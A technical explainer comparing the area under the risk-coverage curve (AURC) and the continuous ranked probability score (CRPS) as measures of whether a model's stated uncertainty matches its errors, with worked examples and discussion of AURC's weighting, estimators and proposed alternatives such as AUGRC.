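# The Area Under the Risk-Coverage Curve and the Continuous Ranked Probability Score: What Each Rewards in a Model's Uncertainty

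## What does it mean for a model's uncertainty to track its errors?

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measure how well a predictive model's stated uncertainty matches its errors. Each is a single number computed on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers, and lower is better. AURC comes from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. It depends only on the model's errors and on how its uncertainty ranks the predictions. CRPS comes from the statistics of forecasting and measures how far a whole predicted distribution lies from the outcome. A model can do well on one and badly on the other because they measure different ways in which uncertainty can track errors.

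Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will spend in hospital. For one patient it predicts 6 days with a spread of 2 days. The spread is a standard deviation, roughly the size of error to expect. The patient goes home after 9 days, so the prediction missed by one and a half spreads. Under a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 13% of outcomes land at least that far from the centre, so this case is only weak evidence about whether the model's spreads are accurate. Judging them requires many patients.

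### Accuracy, order and size

Accuracy is how small the errors are, regardless of the spreads. An uncertainty score is any number that a model attaches to a prediction to indicate how unsure it is; here it is the spread. (Many papers use a confidence score, which reverses the order.) Ranking quality is how well the uncertainty score orders cases from smallest error to largest, so doubling every spread doesn't change it. Scale calibration is how well the sizes of the spreads match the sizes of the errors. For example, the average predicted variance (the square of the spread) might equal the average squared error. A model is overconfident if its spreads are smaller than its errors warrant, and too wide if they are larger.

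A model can have any one of these properties without the other two. The table shows three invented models and four patients. In it, "typical" means the root mean square.

| Invented model | Errors (days) | Stated spreads (days) | Typical error | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate only | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.55 | 5.48 |
| Well ordered only | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 5.48 | 0.55 |
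| Right size only | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.48 for everyone | 5.48 | 5.48 |

The accurate model misses by less than a day, yet its spreads are ten times too wide and run in exactly the wrong order. The well-ordered model makes large errors and is badly overconfident, but its spreads arrange the patients perfectly. The right-size model makes the same large errors and attaches the same spread to every patient, so on average the size is correct and there is no order at all. (The match is only on average: 5.48 days is too much for the patient with the 2-day error and too little for the one with the 8-day error.)

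Multiplying the well-ordered model's spreads by ten would also give them the right size, but no such rescaling could put the right-size model's spreads in order. This is one reason machine-learning researchers often treat size and order as separate problems. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, split uncertainty estimation into "ordinal ranking" and "probability calibration", and concentrated on ranking because effective methods for calibration already existed. For example, a classifier might answer 80% of questions correctly and attach a confidence of 80% to every answer. Its confidence would match its accuracy but wouldn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

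### Calibration, sharpness and honest scores

Statisticians use "calibration" to mean more than agreement between two averages. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines it as the statistical consistency between predicted distributions and observations, which makes it a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions are, so it depends only on the forecasts. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

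A simulated weather example shows why calibration alone is not enough. On each occasion, nature draws a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both state the right amount of uncertainty, since their average squared errors are 1 and 2, matching their stated variances. But the ideal forecaster's distributions are sharper, which makes her forecasts more useful. She too states the same spread every time, so her uncertainty can't rank occasions by difficulty. This is not a fault here, because no occasion is harder for her to predict than another. Ranking quality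 can be assessed only when some cases are harder to predict than others.

Statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasters on calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if reporting any other distribution gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximize. This report treats them as penalties, so lower is better, but the definition is otherwise the same.

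Some plausible scoring rules reward people for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a nurse believes that a patient has a 70% chance of going home by Friday, and her penalty is the distance between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the patient goes home, 0 if not). If she states 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she states 100%, it falls to 0.30, so she does better by exaggerating. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because her expected penalty is then 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.30 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%. The squared penalty is strictly proper, meaning that she minimizes her expected penalty only by stating what she believes. CRPS, which extends the squared penalty from a single yes-or-no event to a whole distribution, is also strictly proper. A measure that depends only on order cannot be, since an honest set of spreads would get the same score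 if every spread were divided by ten.

### What people use the uncertainty for

Whether order or size matters more depends on what someone intends to do with the numbers. One common use is to hand doubtful cases to a person. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe the usual arrangement, which has three parts: a classifier, a function that gives each prediction a confidence score, and a threshold. The system accepts predictions that reach the threshold and rejects the rest, which in a clinic might go to a doctor. Coverage is the fraction of cases on which the system accepts the model's prediction, and selective risk is the average error over those accepted cases only. (Statisticians also speak of the coverage of an interval, meaning the share of outcomes that land inside it, which is a different quantity.)

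If doctors have time to review half of the patients, they will take the half with the widest spreads. With the well-ordered model, this lowers the average error on the remaining patients from 5 days to 3, and the result would be the same if the spreads were in hours or arbitrary units. With the accurate model, the same policy raises the average error from 0.5 to 0.7 days, because the doctors take over the two patients it predicted best. A hospital choosing between the two should still take the accurate model, so ranking quality by itself is not enough to compare models. Real classifiers usually do gain from rejection. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv trained a neural network that erred on about 29% of test images at full coverage and on about 6% of the half it was most confident about. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against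 coverage, and AURC is the curve's average height.

The other broad use is to act on a stated probability or interval directly. Suppose the hospital reserves each bed for the predicted stay plus 1.64 spreads, which would cover 95% of patients if the errors were normal and the spreads correct. The well-ordered model ranks the errors perfectly, but its spread for the patient with the 8-day error is only 0.8 days. The hospital therefore allows 1.3 extra days, and if the error is an overstay, the reservation is about a week too short. With the right-size model, the hospital allows 9 extra days for everyone, which is enough for all four patients but wasteful for most of them.

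The two uses overlap more than this suggests, because deciding which cases to hand over can also require uncertainty of the right size. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a cost-based model of rejection from one in which the designer sets a ceiling on selective risk and maximizes coverage beneath it. With a ceiling, ranking the cases correctly is enough, provided the designer has labelled data on which to find the threshold. In the cost-based model, the size of the uncertainty matters too, because each rejection has a cost. If a wrong prediction costs 1,000 and a review by a reliable expert costs 100, then review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. Even if its ranking is flawless, a classifier that assigns a 5% chance of error to cases where the true rate is 20% will accept them at an expected cost of 200 each, twice the cost of a review.

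Researchers disagree about whether one score should cover both ranking and calibration. Traub and colleagues criticize the use of proper scoring rules to evaluate systems that can reject, because these rules assess the two properties jointly and so dilute the focus on ranking. Joint assessment is what makes the rules attractive to a forecaster whose readers will act on the stated probabilities. Both positions seem right for their intended uses.

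### When the test data differ

It is harder for a model's uncertainty to track its errors under distribution shift, when the data the model is tested or used on differ from its training data. The theory of rejection mostly assumes that there is no shift. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), for instance, assumes that the training cases come from one unknown distribution and defines coverage and risk over that same distribution.

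Suppose the hospital developed its model on surgical wards and now uses it on a geriatric ward. If every error triples while the spreads stay the same, the spreads still rank patients by error as well as before, but they are too small by a factor of three. The ranking may fail too if the errors grow unevenly. For example, the model may give narrow spreads to patients who resemble routine surgical cases, but their stays may now run much longer than predicted. In either case, a threshold that kept the error rate under a target on the surgical wards is not guaranteed to do so on the geriatric ward.

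Shift also makes scores harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so a forecaster may score worse in one season because the weather was harder to predict. Likewise, a model may score worse on shifted data than on its original test set just because the new cases are harder.

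### Where the two scores come from

The option to reject is much older than the risk-coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener name papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies; these gave solutions for the case where the probability distributions are fully known. Many later authors added a reject mechanism to particular learning methods, but El-Yaniv and Wiener found no general account of how much coverage one must give up for a given reduction in error, which they named the risk-coverage trade-off. They wanted a designer to be able to specify a maximum error, such as 2%, and receive the classifier with the largest coverage that meets it. Their own analysis dealt mainly with noise-free problems, in which some available rule classifies every case correctly. Even in this setting, there are data distributions on which any learner of linear classifiers that guarantees zero error must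 reject every case.

In 2018 Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because they wanted to compare confidence scores for neural networks and found no agreed way to do it. One group had reported proper scoring rules, and another the area under a different curve. Geifman and colleagues also proposed a version of AURC that subtracts the best value attainable for the same classifier. Traub and colleagues call AURC the most prevalent measure of its kind even as they criticize it, and Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call it the foremost one for classifiers that can reject inputs.

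Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, proposed CRPS as a way to pay experts for honest distributions over quantities such as prices or temperatures. They objected that existing rules for continuous quantities depended on the density the expert had placed on the exact value that occurred, but not on how much probability lay close by. Their rule scores the expert's stated probability that the quantity falls below a threshold, and adds up these scores over all thresholds. They acknowledge in a footnote that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by another route. A recent review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), cites the journal version for the definition: Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Gneiting and Raftery, whose report appeared as a journal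 article in 2007, set CRPS within a general theory of proper scoring rules. They observed that it had lately attracted the attention of meteorologists, and suggested that it might serve as a standard score for forecasts of real-valued quantities.

Both scores are now used to evaluate uncertainty in large language models. Developers use a model's uncertainty, among other things, to decide when a system should abstain, ask for clarification or reason for longer. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers on the uncertainty of these models. They list AURC as a ranking metric and CRPS as the proper scoring rule for continuous labels. Of the 146 papers that test whether uncertainty predicts the correctness of an answer, 81 report only ranking metrics, which do not check the size of the stated uncertainty. Liang and colleagues add that researchers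 often report ranking results as if they were evidence of calibration.

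## How is AURC computed, and which errors count most?

AURC needs two numbers for each test case: the model's uncertainty score and the loss on its prediction. For a classifier the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that selective risk is an error rate. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, a comparison of scores for detecting an image classifier's mistakes, uses the calculation in its plainest form:

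1. Sort the N test cases from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest.
2. For every k from 1 to N, average the losses of the first k cases. This average, R_k, is the selective risk when the system accepts exactly k cases, which is a coverage of k/N.
3. Average the N values of R_k. The result is AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

The curve starts at a coverage of 1/N rather than 0, because a system that accepts nothing has no error rate.

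Step 1 is ambiguous when several cases have the same score. Suppose a classifier answers three questions. It gives its highest confidence score to a right answer and the same lower score to the other two answers, one right and one wrong. AURC is (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 0.111 if the right one of the tied pair comes first in the file, and (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278 if the wrong one does. Gogulapati takes the expected value of each R_k over random orderings of the tied cases, which gives 0.194. The formula that Zhou and colleagues use treats a tied group as a block, since no threshold can separate its members, and gives (0 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 0.222. Geifman and colleagues assumed in their definition that all the scores differ. The choice of method hardly matters with continuous scores, but it can matter a good deal for a model that states its confidence in round numbers.

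### Why rescaling the score changes nothing

The uncertainty scores affect AURC only through the order in which they sort the cases. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score, such as doubling or, for positive scores, squaring or taking a logarithm, preserves that order and any ties. The losses don't change either, so every R_k stays the same, and so does their average. For example, a model that reports standard deviations gets the same AURC if it reports variances instead.

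The proof covers functions of the score itself, and some common adjustments are not. A neural classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate the probabilities, divides all the logits by one constant T. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that this does not change the ranking if the confidence score is the largest logit. If the score is the largest probability, the ranking can change, because that probability depends on all the logits. For example, at T = 1, a prediction with logits 1, 0 and −10 has a largest probability of 0.73, and one with logits 1.5, 0 and 0 has a largest probability of 0.69, so the classifier is more confident in the first. At T = 0.5, these probabilities become 0.88 and 0.91, so it is more confident in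 the second.

### Ten cases with two errors

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. Rank 1 is the prediction with the highest confidence, and rank 10 the one with the lowest. The table gives the selective risk R_k for two placements of the errors.

| Cases accepted (k) | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0 |
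| 4 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| **Average (AURC)** | **0.303** | **0.149** |

Accuracy is 0.8 and failure AUROC is 0.5 in both columns, but one AURC is about twice the other. Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn right one. With errors at ranks 1 and 10, one error comes before all eight right predictions and the other after all of them, so 8 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order. With errors at ranks 5 and 6, each error comes after four right predictions, which also puts 8 of the 16 pairs in the correct order.

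The two curves also cross. If a hospital sent only the least certain case to a doctor, its error rate on the rest would be 11% with errors at ranks 1 and 10, and 22% with errors at ranks 5 and 6. It should therefore prefer the first arrangement, even though its AURC is worse. Cattelan and Silva point out that when two risk-coverage curves cross, the better model depends on the coverage at which it will be used, and AURC doesn't show this.

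### The weight of one error

The difference between 0.303 and 0.149 comes from how often each error enters the averages. A case at rank r belongs to the first k cases whenever k is at least r. It therefore contributes its loss, divided by k, to R_r, R_(r+1) and so on up to R_N. Adding up these contributions and dividing by N gives the weight of rank r:

w_r = (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N) / N = (H_N − H_(r−1)) / N

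Here H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H_0 is 0. AURC is the sum of w_r times the loss at rank r. The weights add up to 1, so AURC is a weighted average of the losses, whereas the ordinary error rate gives every loss a weight of 1/N.

For ten cases, the weights from rank 1 to rank 10 are 0.293, 0.193, 0.143, 0.110, 0.085, 0.065, 0.048, 0.034, 0.021 and 0.010. An error on the most confident prediction counts about 29 times as much as one on the least confident. Errors at ranks 1 and 10 add up to about 0.30, and errors at ranks 5 and 6 to about 0.15.

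A model's AURC can improve even when its accuracy and failure AUROC both get worse. Suppose the classifier makes three errors, at ranks 4, 5 and 6, instead of two, at ranks 1 and 10. Its accuracy falls to 0.7 and its failure AUROC to 0.43 (9 of 21 pairs), but its AURC improves from 0.303 to 0.259. Traub and colleagues construct a similar case with 20 predictions and regard this behaviour as a defect.

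The same weighting has a compact form for a whole population of cases. Let G be the fraction of the population in which the model has no more confidence than in a given case, so that a fraction 1 − G ranks above it. The system accepts this case at every coverage c from 1 − G to 1, and at each of these its loss has a weight of 1/c in the average. Integrating 1/c from 1 − G to 1 gives −ln(1 − G). Zhou and colleagues, who derived this result, write the population AURC as

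AURC = E[−ln(1 − G) × loss]

where E is the average over the population. The weight −ln(1 − G) averages 1. It is 0.69 for the median case, 2.3 for a case with a tenth of the population above it, and 6.9 for a case with a thousandth above it. It has no upper limit. Integrating it over the ranks shows where the weight lies: the most confident tenth of cases carry 33% of it, the most confident half 85%, and the least confident half the remaining 15%.

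In a large test set, a single error among the most confident predictions can therefore account for most of a good model's AURC. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 cases and ranks them all last by confidence. Its AURC is 0.00005. If its most confident prediction is also wrong, AURC rises by 0.00098, to about twenty times its previous value, while accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.99%.

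One reason to give the most confident predictions the largest weights is that the system accepts them at every threshold, and a user who accepts only a few cases sees little else. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that AURC gives extremely large weights to highly confident cases, even though their relative order usually means little. To train classifiers, they use a modified version in which the weight stops growing above a chosen confidence level. Traub and colleagues propose a different measure, AUGRC, whose weights fall in even steps from the first rank to the last.

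### How well a test set estimates AURC

The AURC of a test set is an estimate of the population value. Zhou and colleagues studied two estimators. The first is the ordinary calculation, which gives the case at rank r the weight H_N − H_(r−1) before dividing by N. The second replaces this weight with −ln(r/(N+1)), which is always slightly smaller. Sorting takes most of the running time in both, so the time grows roughly as N ln N, whereas a direct implementation that recomputes the risk at every threshold takes time proportional to N².

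Both sets of weights are biased and tend to be too large for cases with low confidence and too small for cases with very high confidence. For example, in a batch of 8 cases no weight can exceed H_8 = 2.72, but a case in the top thousandth of the population should have a weight of at least 6.9. The bias shrinks as the sample grows.

The estimated weights also vary from sample to sample, and again the most confident cases, whose errors count most, are the worst affected. For a case at population percentile β in a test set of N cases, the mean squared error of the estimated weight is on the order of β / (N(1 − β) + 1). With 1,000 test cases, this is about 0.001 at the median and about 0.5 at the 99.9th percentile.

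Even so, both estimators converge on the population AURC. Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of √(ln N / N) if the average squared loss is finite. An ordinary average converges slightly faster, at 1/√N. Going from 100 test cases to 10,000 shrinks 1/√N by a factor of 10 and √(ln N / N) by a factor of about 7.

To test the estimators, Zhou and colleagues divided the test sets of three image datasets and one Amazon reviews dataset into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases, and compared each batch's AURC with that of the whole test set. Both methods' estimates approached the full-set value as the batches grew. In theory the ordinary weights have the smaller mean squared error, but in the experiments the logarithmic ones often gave the more accurate AURC.

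They also tested SELE, a simpler score from *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, in which a case's weight is its rank counted from the least confident, divided by N. SELE was meant as a lower bound on AURC that is easier to optimize during training, and twice its value as an upper bound. In the tests, SELE underestimated AURC and did not reliably improve with larger batches. Doubled SELE can also fall below AURC. If a classifier makes five predictions and only the surest is wrong, that error has a weight of 2.28 in AURC and 2 in doubled SELE. Since calculating AURC exactly is just as fast, there is little reason to use SELE. Zhou and colleagues used AURC directly as a training objective. After 30 further rounds of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one network had an AURC of 0.0447, against 0.0497 with the standard loss.

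### Regression and the sparsification error curve

AURC can also be computed with losses other than 0 and 1. For a model that predicts a quantity, the loss is usually the squared error, and R_k is then the mean squared error of the k cases with the narrowest spreads. Each case's squared error is multiplied by the weight of its rank, so a 10-day error adds 100 times as much to AURC as a 1-day error at the same rank.

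Of the two invented hospital models from the previous section, the well-ordered one has squared errors of 4, 16, 36 and 64, from its most to its least confident prediction. Its selective risks are therefore 4, 10, 18.7 and 30, and its AURC is 15.7. The accurate model ranks its patients in exactly the wrong order, but its selective risks are 0.64, 0.50, 0.39 and 0.30, and its AURC is 0.46. The well-ordered model scores 34 times worse despite its perfect ranking, because its absolute errors are ten times larger.

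Computer vision researchers met this problem separately, under other names. A sparsification plot is a risk-coverage curve read from right to left. It starts with the error over all cases and tracks the error on those that remain as the evaluator removes the most uncertain cases first. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018), a paper on estimating how each pixel moves between video frames, compares this curve with an oracle curve, made by removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. Each model has its own oracle curve, so the paper subtracts it from the model's curve. The difference is called the sparsification error, and the area under it is called AUSE.

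*Structured SIR* (2026), which concerns the alignment of images, writes AUSE for a set of N image elements as

AUSE = (1/N) × Σ [mean error of the i least uncertain − mean error of the i elements with the smallest errors]

with the sum running over i from 1 to N. The first term, averaged over i, is AURC with the chosen error as the loss. The second is the AURC of a perfect ordering. AUSE is therefore AURC minus the best value attainable with the same errors, and it is zero when the ranking is perfect.

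Papers use different error measures to compute AURC, so their values are not always comparable. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) uses the mean absolute error. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), on forecasts of river flow, gives the root mean squared error as its example. *ImmuVis* (2026), on images of tissue, reports both, and notes that the version with absolute error depends more on the bulk of the errors and less on outliers. With the root mean squared error, the evaluator takes a square root at each coverage before averaging over coverages. The result is not a sum of contributions from each case, so the harmonic weights apply only approximately.

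Subtracting the oracle doesn't put models on a common scale either. With absolute errors, the well-ordered hospital model has an AUSE of 0. The accurate model, which ranks patients in reverse, has an AUSE of 0.30 days. The right-size model, which gives every patient the same spread and so doesn't rank them, has an AUSE of 1.5 days. The accurate model scores better than the right-size model despite its reversed ranking, only because its errors are smaller. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) notes that raw AUSE combines the scale of the errors with the quality of the ranking, and uses a normalised version to compare conditions.

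### How accuracy enters the score

For a classifier, we can calculate exactly how much of AURC reflects accuracy. If a classifier has an overall error rate of e on a large test set and its uncertainty score is uninformative, the score ranks the examples in random order. The expected error rate is then e at every coverage, so AURC is e.

If the ordering is perfect, all the errors come last. The selective risk is zero until the coverage reaches 1 − e. Beyond that, at coverage c, the accepted cases contain errors amounting to a fraction c − (1 − e) of the test set, so the selective risk is 1 − (1 − e)/c. The area under this part of the curve, from 1 − e to 1, is

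AURC of a perfect ordering = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

which is approximately e²/2 when e is small. Geifman and colleagues derived this formula as an approximation to an exact sum. For their CIFAR-100 classifier, with 10,000 test images, the sum gives 0.04802 and the formula 0.04800. In small samples the gap is larger: for ten cases with two errors, the sum gives 0.031 and the formula 0.021.

If the ordering is exactly backwards, all the errors come first, and a similar calculation gives an AURC of e − e ln e. The table lists these values for four error rates.

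| Error rate | Perfect ordering | Uninformative ordering | Reversed ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 0.150 | 0.435 |
| 30% | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.661 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.500 | 0.847 |

A classifier that is wrong half the time but ranks its errors perfectly has an AURC of 0.153, slightly worse than the 0.150 of one that is wrong 15% of the time and whose confidence scores are unrelated to which answers are wrong. Likewise, an AURC of 0.05 could come from an uninformative confidence score at 5% error or a perfect one at 30%. Combining accuracy and ranking this way may suit someone choosing a complete system, since fewer errors and better-ranked errors both help. However, it makes AURC unsuitable for comparing how well two models' uncertainty ranks their errors.

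### Excess and normalised AURC

Geifman and colleagues subtracted the AURC of a perfect ordering from the model's AURC and called the result excess AURC. It is zero for a perfect ordering at any error rate, and they said it allows meaningful comparisons across problems.

Subtracting the optimal AURC gives a perfect ranking a score of zero at any accuracy, but the excess AURC of an uninformative score still depends on accuracy. It equals e − [e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)] = −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.049 at 5% error and 0.347 at 50%. An excess AURC of 0.049 therefore means no ranking ability at 5% error but a very good ranking at 50%. According to Cattelan and Silva, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a study of 523 classifiers, showed that excess AURC remains highly sensitive to the error rate. Galil and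 colleagues suggested failure AUROC instead.

Cattelan and Silva preferred to keep a measure tied to AURC, because a score tuned for the best failure AUROC need not have the best AURC. They divide excess AURC by its value for an uninformative score:

normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ordering) / (e − AURC of a perfect ordering)

A perfect ordering now gets 0 and an uninformative one 1, whatever the error rate. A ranking worse than random gets more than 1.

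The change can reverse a comparison. Geifman and colleagues report excess AURC for networks on four image datasets, using the largest predicted probability as the confidence score. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation from their results.

| Images | Error rate | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.5% | 0.0042 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 0.0048 | 0.08 |
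| CIFAR-100 | 29.2% | 0.0510 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 30.4% | 0.0997 | 0.40 |

The network for house numbers ranks its errors slightly better than the one for CIFAR-10 according to excess AURC, but worse according to normalised AURC. Geifman and colleagues observed that excess AURC was larger on the harder datasets and considered this an advantage. It is a weakness in a measure of ranking alone, although accuracy does not explain the whole pattern. The last two networks have similar error rates, yet excess AURC is still about twice as large on ImageNet.

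Normalising AURC removes most, but not all, of its dependence on accuracy. Suppose half of a classifier's errors rank last in confidence and the other half are scattered at random among its right answers. Its failure AUROC is 0.75 at any error rate. If the error rate rises from 5% to 50%, excess AURC increases eightfold, from 0.025 to 0.203, while normalised AURC increases only from 0.51 to 0.58. Traub and colleagues also object that normalised AURC is a linear function of AURC and so still weights confident errors heavily. In the ten-case example, normalised AURC is 1.61 with errors at ranks 1 and 10 and 0.70 with errors at ranks 5 and 6, though failure AUROC is 0.5 for both orderings.

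Cattelan and Silva applied their measure to 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. One of the most accurate architectures, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had a normalised AURC of 0.44, and its selective risk did not fall below 5% at any coverage. They then replaced its confidence score without retraining the network. The new score divides each case's logits by a measure of their overall size and takes the largest result. Because each case has its own divisor, the new score can change the order of the cases, unlike the rescaling in the proof above. Normalised AURC fell to 0.17, and the classifier could reach a 2% error rate while accepting 55% of the images. Tuning of this kind brought considerable gains for 58 of the 84 classifiers.

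After the tuning, more accurate classifiers still tended to have better normalised AURC. Cattelan and Silva take this to mean that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. But normalised AURC still depends on the error rate in a way that favours more accurate classifiers, which may explain part of the correlation. Their result for plain AURC is clearer. Once every classifier had a well-tuned confidence score, ranking them by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

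## Is AURC the right summary, and what has been proposed instead?

Critics object to AURC on two grounds. Traub and colleagues argue that it puts too much weight on confident errors and can therefore improve when a model gets worse. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object that it does not measure whether a confidence score means anything as a probability. The two groups propose conflicting replacements. For high-stakes uses, Estienne and colleagues recommend a form of their metric that penalizes confident errors without limit, which is close to what Traub and colleagues wanted to eliminate.

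### Counting errors against all cases

Selective risk is the number of errors among accepted cases divided by the number of accepted cases. Traub and colleagues divide the same errors by the number of all cases and call the result generalized risk. Suppose a hospital accepts 100 of 1,000 predictions, and 20 of those 100 are wrong. Selective risk is 20%, which is what a doctor should tell a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. Generalized risk is 2%, the chance that any given patient will receive a wrong prediction that nobody reviews.

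AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. Earlier authors called the same curve an error-retention curve. With N test cases, an error at rank r is among the accepted cases at N − r + 1 of the N coverages and adds 1/N to the generalized risk at each, so its weight in the average over coverages is (N − r + 1)/N². For ten cases, the weights fall in even steps from 0.10 to 0.01, whereas those of AURC fall from 0.293 to 0.010. In a large population, an error with only a thousandth of cases ranked above it counts twice as much as one at the median in AUGRC, and ten times as much in AURC.

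AUGRC also has a simple closed form, which comes from counting pairs. N − r + 1 is the number of cases at rank r or lower, so N² × AUGRC counts, for every error, the cases that rank no higher than it does. These are of three sorts:

- Right answers in which the model has less confidence than in the error. Over all errors, their number is (1 − failure AUROC) × right answers × errors.
- Other errors further down the ranking. With m errors, there are m(m − 1)/2 such pairs.
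- The error itself, which adds m in total.

Dividing by N² and writing acc for accuracy gives

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

plus a remainder of (1 − acc)/(2N), which vanishes as the test set grows. Traub and colleagues reach the same formula by integration. It equals the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is an error and the model has more confidence in it than in the second.

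The second term depends only on accuracy, and the first disappears when the ranking is perfect. A classifier with a 20% error rate therefore scores 0.02 at best and 0.10 if its confidence is uninformative. The formula also shows that AUGRC always falls if accuracy or failure AUROC rises and the other stays the same. Traub and colleagues call this property monotonicity and require it of any summary. AURC doesn't have it, as the ten-case example shows:

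| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

Unlike AURC, AUGRC rates the classifier with three errors worse than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10. (These are exact values for ten cases; without the remainder, the formula gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.165.)

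A single confident error still raises AUGRC, but much less than it raises AURC. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases and 100 errors at the bottom of the ranking, adding one error at the very top multiplies AURC by about twenty and AUGRC by three.

AUGRC is no better than AURC for comparing only how well classifiers rank their errors, because accuracy affects it even more strongly. A classifier that is wrong half the time but ranks its errors perfectly has almost the same AURC as one that is wrong 15% of the time and has an uninformative score, but their AUGRCs are 0.125 and 0.075 respectively.

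### Does the choice change any conclusions?

Traub and colleagues used AURC and AUGRC to rank 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and the CIFAR sets. They resampled each test set 500 times with replacement, ranked the scores on every sample and averaged the ranks. The top three scores differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the six datasets. Significance tests indicated that the rankings were stable under each measure, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in which test images were chosen.

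The effect looks smaller in the paper's table of rankings on the original test sets, without resampling. The same three scores lead under both measures for the wildlife photographs, the tissue slides and CIFAR-100. Some of the other changes in rank involve near-ties. On BREEDS, a regrouped set of ImageNet photographs, one score drops from third place under AURC to seventh under AUGRC, but the AUGRC values in fourth to seventh place lie between 0.00686 and 0.00689. Another score climbs from seventh to second, and that change does not involve a near-tie. The choice of measure clearly can matter, though "five of six" probably overstates how often it would change a practical decision.

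Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One trains a network to hold back a reserve when it is unsure of its answer, and the other averages a network's predictions over several runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each. The first was more accurate and had the better failure AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. Four of the first method's 446 errors were among roughly the most confident quarter of its predictions, and these four caused the early peaks in its selective risk and raised its AURC considerably. They looked at the images behind both methods' most confident errors and found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels.

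Mislabeled images are a serious practical objection to AURC. If a label is wrong, a confident "error" may be a right answer, and AURC gives it the largest penalty available. So few images are involved that anyone who reports AURC can partly fix this by checking the labels of the dozen most confident errors by hand.

### How much weight do confident errors deserve?

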